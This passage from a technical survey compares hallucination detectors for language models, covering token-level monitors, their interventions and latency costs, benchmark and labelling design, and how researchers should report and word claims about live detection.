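*UniProbe*, by Samuel, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, presents a monitor of this kind for models that describe images. The detector treats image patches, words of the question and words of the response as points in a network, and uses the model's attention to connect them. If a token's hallucination score passes the threshold, software rejects the token, bans its first piece and has the model choose again. For example, if a caption begins "A child in a red" and the model adds "hat" when the image shows no hat, the next choice might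 be "shirt". The model would then write the rest of the caption to follow "shirt", and a stored caption with "hat" would not contain that continuation.

The intervention removed up to 55% of hallucinated objects, and generation took 6% longer. A caption could also avoid false objects by mentioning fewer things, but the score on SPICE, a standard measure of caption quality, was 0.222 with the monitor and 0.214 without it.

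A detector's score on a stored benchmark may come from a version with different architecture and training from the one used live. When UniProbe checks finished text, one of its components reads the response in both directions, so it can use later words to judge earlier ones. The live version, which can intervene, replaces this with a component that reads only forwards. Samuel and colleagues also retrain the detector on captions written by the model it will monitor, because the captions in token-level benchmarks come from other models.

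### Detection without repair

A correct alarm helps only if the response to it works. Ant Group tested this with SingProbe-Med, a monitor for a medical language model with 100 billion parameters. When the monitor expects a harmful error, it activates a second copy of the model that Ant Group trained to make medical mistakes. The software then lowers the probability of the tokens this copy favours. For each candidate token, the new score is

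(1 + α) × original model's score − α × error-prone copy's score,

where α sets the strength of the correction. Only tokens that the original model already ranks highly can be chosen.

The system has a detection AUROC of 0.85. When false positives are limited to 10%, it catches 52% of harmful answers, and 92% of the answers it flags are harmful (its precision). At a 1% limit, it catches only 12% of harmful answers. The figures at the 10% limit imply that about 70% of the test answers were harmful. If 5% were, precision at that limit would be about 21%. In answers that contained an error, 55% of first activations came by the time a reader could confirm the error.

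To measure the benefit, Ant Group compared answers to the same prompts with and without the intervention. The intervention turned 12.6% of wrong answers into safe ones and another 12.5% into answers that the judges couldn't classify. It also changed 1.8% of safe answers into ones that were no longer safe. If answers changed only when the intervention ran, the published rates imply that it ran on about 83% of the wrong answers and 27% of the safe ones. Fewer than one in six of the wrong answers it ran on would then have become safe.

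Whether the intervention does more good than harm depends on how common errors are. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the intervention would, at these rates, correct about 6 of them and spoil about 17 of the right ones. It would correct as many as it spoiled if about 13% of answers were wrong. The real harm could be smaller, because the system activated on only 4.7% of questions in HealthBench, a general medical benchmark, and on none in five other benchmarks. Running the correction all the time did more harm, lowering the model's average score on two mathematics competitions from 67 to 60.

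### The cost of running a monitor

OpenHalDet measures the time taken to process a batch of examples, but someone reading a live answer notices the wait for the first token and the pauses between tokens. Ant Group measured both for SingProbe on Ling-3.0-flash, with prompts of 8,192 tokens, answers of 1,024 tokens and between 1 and 32 requests at once. The monitor lengthened the average pause between tokens by 0.2% to 0.5%. When it also scored the prompt, the wait for the first token grew by about 1% to 2%.

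Intervention adds more time than monitoring. The medical model took 37.3 seconds on average to answer a request, and Ant Group estimates that the monitor's signals added less than 0.1 seconds. Running the error-prone copy throughout raised the time to 60.9 seconds. Activating it on demand, for at most 64 tokens, brought the time down to an estimated 39.2 seconds and kept 93% of the repairs made by running it throughout, but spoiled 2.5% of safe answers instead of 1.8%.

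### Offline rank and benefit in use

The results above don't show whether detectors that rank higher offline also bring more benefit when they intervene. Ant Group's online hallucination test comes closest, because it ranks five detectors in nearly the same order as the offline test, but both tests measure AUROC rather than benefit. The medical test measures benefit, but for only one monitor.

There is reason to expect monitors to rank differently in use than they do offline. For software that stops an answer at the first alarm, a monitor with Kelp's scores on SingStreamBench could be a worse choice than SingProbe despite its higher response AUROC, because it is less precise about where a hallucination starts. If the software only adds a warning at the end, the location wouldn't matter, and Kelp's small lead in response AUROC might make it the better choice.

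## How to design and report the comparison

A researcher can answer most of the open questions about a detector with stored responses, provided that the model under test generated them and the researcher runs each detector on partial as well as complete responses. The model has to generate new responses only to measure the delay that a monitor adds and the effect of acting on its alarms.

The sequence below is an inference from the results so far. No published guideline sets out all of it, but published advice on some parts follows.

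### A comparison in six stages

| Stage | Question it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The tested model writes the responses and people label them | Which errors does this model make, and how often? | Labels |
| 2. Each detector scores the full responses | How well does it separate finished responses? | Little for probes, extra responses for resampling methods |
| 3. Each detector scores prefixes only | How much of that performance is available during generation? | Marking where each error begins |
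| 4. A text-only control and an observer take the same tests | Do the generator's hidden states add anything? | Two more detectors to train, and an observer pass over each response |
| 5. The researcher fixes thresholds on separate data | What does the detector achieve at a setting an operator could choose? | More labelled responses |
| 6. The model answers new prompts with the best monitors active | Does acting on the alarms help? | New labels for every monitor |

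In stage 1, the prompts should resemble those the model will get in use. The software saves the token IDs, the settings and the hidden states. In a 32-layer model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, the states for one token take up 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 0.26 MB. Three thousand answers of 200 tokens would fill about 157 GB, so a researcher short of disk space may prefer to save only the token IDs and run the answers through the model again to recompute the hidden states. The researcher then splits the answers into separate sets for training, threshold setting and testing, with no question or source document in more than one set.

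Stage 3 repeats the test on the first 20, 40 or 80 tokens of each response. Fixed token counts work better than fractions such as "the first half", because a live detector doesn't know how long the response will be. A passive monitor needs no new run, but a static probe needs a new average over those tokens. Testing the probe as originally trained shows whether it would work live, and retraining it on prefixes shows whether a probe of that design could.

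The main prefix test should include a hallucinated response only if its first error falls within the prefix, since an alarm before the error can at best predict it. The following invented results use the same responses in both columns.

| Detector | AUROC, full response | AUROC, first 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Static probe | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Monitor | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Observer probe | 0.81 | 0.77 |
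| Text-only classifier | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The static probe would be the best choice for checking finished answers but the worst for stopping them early. On prefixes, it scores below a text-only classifier, so there is no sign that access to hidden states helps it there. The monitor beats the text classifier by 0.08 but the observer by only 0.01, so its score is little evidence of an intrinsic signal. These comparisons are fair only if the text classifier and the observer are trained on the same labels as the other detectors.

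For stage 5, the researcher might choose the threshold that 5% of correct responses reach at least once, and keep it for the test set. The number of labelled responses limits how accurately this threshold can be set. With 200 correct responses, a threshold with a true rate of 5% will usually have a measured rate between 2% and 8%. With 1,000, the range narrows to about 3.6% to 6.4%.

Stage 6 can be small. If the model answers 300 new prompts once without a monitor and once with each of two monitors, there are 900 answers to label. A model that gets 20% of its answers wrong would make about 60 errors without a monitor, which is enough to detect a large benefit but not to rank two similar monitors. If the software only replaces flagged answers with "I don't know", the researcher can calculate the outcome from the stored responses and use the live run only to measure delays.

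### What the published guidelines ask for

Dubanowska and colleagues advise researchers to start from a rigorous mathematical definition of hallucination. They then list five checks:

1. Compare the detector with naive classifiers based on features of the training set, such as the type of task.
2. Compare it with simple linear probes.
3. Train or tune it on one dataset and test it on another, even if it learns without labels.
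4. Check that a suspected truth signal obeys logical rules, such as those for negation.
5. Try to mark the incorrect part of the answer.

Under the fourth check, a detector that gives "The tower opened in 1889" a low score would have to give "The tower did not open in 1889" a high one. Dubanowska and colleagues cite Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance on negated sentences. A probe that fails this check doesn't track truth in general, though an operator might still use it if the model rarely writes negated sentences.

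Belikova and Rykov ask researchers to report, with each score, the source of the detector's supervision, the calibration protocol (how they set the threshold) and the aggregation rule. They don't ask for particular tests. Li and colleagues also want researchers to report the resources used to gather the detector's inputs, such as extra responses.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, consider the benchmark itself. They list seven desirable properties:

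- responses that models wrote naturally, without instructions to hallucinate
- test labels that people have verified
- long source documents
- training labels with realistic mistakes
- both contradictions of the source and unsupported additions
- responses from several models
- several subject areas

They call the first two must-haves. In their tests, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval's ready-made answers, but only 0.67 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.66 on TRIVIA+, a benchmark they built to have all seven properties. Besides using natural responses, TRIVIA+ has much longer documents than HaluEval. The detector's F1 on TRIVIA+ was 0.73 with documents under 1,000 characters and 0.50 with those over 5,000. Even 0.73 is far below the HaluEval score, so document length can't explain the whole gap.

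### Where the recommendations differ

**Labels.** Chen and colleagues want humans to verify test labels, while Li and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini. *The Illusion of Progress* calls for evaluation based on meaning, which either approach could satisfy.

On TRIVIA+, a language-model judge agreed with 74.9% of the human labels. A detector that used the judge's prompt with three added examples had an F1 of 0.69 against the human labels and 0.93 against the judge's. The judge and this detector appear to be the same model, so the 0.93 mostly measures how consistent the model's labels are. For the fine-tuned Mistral-7B, the judge's labels raised F1 from 0.66 to 0.71 but lowered accuracy from 73% to 69%.

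One person's label isn't reliable either. Trained annotators working alone were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time, so Chen and colleagues collected up to six labels per item. Imperfect labels did less damage in training the detector, where replacing human labels with the judge's lowered the fine-tuned detector's F1 only from 0.66 to 0.64. This supports their use of human-verified labels for testing and imperfect labels for training. The data for setting thresholds presumably needs human labels too, since wrong labels there would shift the false-positive rate.

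Dubanowska and colleagues want detectors tested on a different dataset from the one used for training, but Li and colleagues train and test supervised detectors on different parts of the same dataset. Testing on a new dataset shows how well a detector transfers, while testing on the same one shows what an operator could expect after labelling some of the model's own answers. Reporting both results would let readers use the one that fits their situation.

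Natural responses may be off-policy, meaning that a model other than the one being probed wrote them. The answers in TRIVIA+ come from Gemma-7b, Mixtral 8x7b and a commercial model that Chen and colleagues can't name for legal reasons. Only about a third of these answers are on-policy for a probe on Gemma, and outsiders can't read the commercial model's hidden states. A benchmark can therefore have all seven properties and still be unsuitable for testing whether a model's hidden states reveal its own errors.

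Chen and colleagues also kept only questions on which the commercial model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, to find more hallucinations. An operator should therefore not expect the 35% hallucination rate in TRIVIA+ to hold in use.

Dubanowska and colleagues want detectors to mark which part of an answer is wrong. Li and colleagues label only whole responses, because smaller units are hard to define consistently across tasks such as coding and summarization.

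Marking errors also requires a rule for scoring a monitor's flags against the marks. Suppose an annotator marks "opened in 1899" and a monitor flags only "1899". An exact-match rule gives the monitor 0. Character F1 gives it 0.44, because it flagged four of the 14 marked characters and nothing else. Span Coverage F1, which Belikova and Rykov propose, gives it 1, because the flagged text lies entirely inside the marked text. Flagging a single marked character would also score 1, so they advise reporting Span Coverage F1 with a measure of overlap.

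Where the annotator marks the start of an error also affects the measured delay. An alarm at "1899" is two tokens late if the marked error begins at "opened", but has no delay if it begins at the date. Instructions to annotators should therefore define where an error starts.

### What to disclose

Some of these items come from published advice. Those marked "inferred" follow from the results in earlier sections.

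| Item | What to state | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the text | Who wrote the responses, and whether the detector reads a different model | Belikova and Rykov |
| Replay or live | Where the hidden states come from, and whether a replay used the same prompt, tokens and precision | Inferred |
| Look-ahead | Which later tokens each score uses | Inferred |
| Changes to each detector | Differences from the original in input, training and output | Inferred |
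| Test labels | Who assigned them, how many per item, and how often annotators disagreed | Chen and colleagues |
| Training labels | Which labels each detector learned from | Belikova and Rykov |
| Aggregation | The rule that turns token scores into a response score | Belikova and Rykov |
| Threshold source | The data and target used to set it | Belikova and Rykov |
| Prevalence | The share of hallucinated responses in the test, and the share expected in use | Inferred |
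| Timing | Detection delay at a stated cumulative false-positive rate | Inferred |
| Cost | Time to gather the detector's input as well as to compute the score | Li and colleagues |

### Rewording a claim about live detection

In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) argue from tests on finished answers that detection during generation is feasible. They had LLaMA-2-7B answer questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD v2 and recorded its hidden states at every layer for up to 96 steps, filling the remaining steps with zeros when an answer was shorter. They used Mistral-7B to judge whether the passage supported each answer.

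Five probes were trained to predict the judge's labels, each giving one score per answer. The simplest averages the states over all layers and steps, and the others combine them in more complex ways. On 5,000 separate answers, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.86.

The paper then describes a system that applies the trained probe at every token before adding it to the output, and calls this behaviour "directly supported by our empirical evaluations". But the detection tests ran the probes only on the saved states of finished answers. A probe might not work on an unfinished answer, because padding it with zeros makes it look much like a short finished one.

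The timing test has a similar limit, because it ran each probe only once per answer. On 50 questions, LLaMA took 4.33 seconds on average to write an answer, and the probes added between 1.3 and 6.7 milliseconds. If the slowest probe ran at each of 96 steps, it would add about 0.64 seconds, or 15% of the average generation time. The probe with the best test AUROC would add about 8%. Redesigning a probe to reuse its earlier calculations could reduce the added time.

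The results also don't show that hidden states are necessary. The text baselines measure similarity between answers, and none is a classifier trained on the judge's labels. Reversing their scores would raise their AUROCs from 0.41–0.42 to 0.58–0.59. The table that compares them with the best probe also lists the wrong figures for that probe, with an F1 of 0.71 and an accuracy of 0.66 instead of the 0.66 and 0.80 in the main results.

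The evidence supports a narrower claim:

> Probes on LLaMA-2-7B's hidden states predicted a Mistral-7B judge's labels for LLaMA-2-7B's 5,000 finished answers to SQuAD v2 questions, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86. Each probe used up to 96 steps of an answer at once. We have not tested the probes on unfinished answers, so we do not know whether they can give a warning during generation.

Salehmohamed and colleagues released the hidden states for each step, so another researcher could test the larger claim with fairly little work by replacing the later steps with zeros and scoring the probes again. Measuring detection delay would take more work, because the judge's labels don't show where an error begins.

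### Sentences for two common cases

For a monitor that a researcher has tested only offline, the caveat depends on who wrote the text. With the invented results from the staged comparison, it could read:

> The monitor had an AUROC of 0.82 on stored answers from the model it monitors, using the highest token score in each answer. It scores each token without using later ones, so a live run that produced the same answers would give nearly the same scores. We did not test what happens when an alarm changes the answer.

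If other models wrote the answers, the second sentence would be wrong. The researcher could replace it with "Other models wrote these answers, and the monitor may perform differently on its own model's text."

For a static probe that its developer proposes for live use, the caveat should give the prefix result:

> The probe had an AUROC of 0.86 on finished answers, but 0.68 when it had only the first 40 tokens. The higher figure does not measure how well the probe would work for stopping answers early.

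If the developer has not run a prefix test, they could write, "The probe averages hidden states over the finished answer, and we have not tested a version that works during generation."

### Placing the caveat

Salehmohamed and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They write in the introduction that they don't claim to have fully solved early detection, and in the limitations section that they have no token-level experiment on how early a warning could reliably trigger a correction. The passage that proposes the live system contains neither statement, so a reader who turns straight to it will probably assume that live detection was tested.

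A researcher who compiles a table from ten papers may copy an AUROC of 0.86 without reading the limitations section. A paper can keep the most important condition next to the number by heading the results column "AUROC, finished answers" and by stating that condition in the same sentence as the score in the abstract.

A caveat in that position should name the specific problem and, if possible, the direction of its effect. For example, "The average includes later tokens, which may raise the score above what the probe would achieve live" helps readers adjust the figure, whereas "results may not generalise" could apply to any study. Limits that affect every result equally, such as using a single model, can stay in the limitations section.
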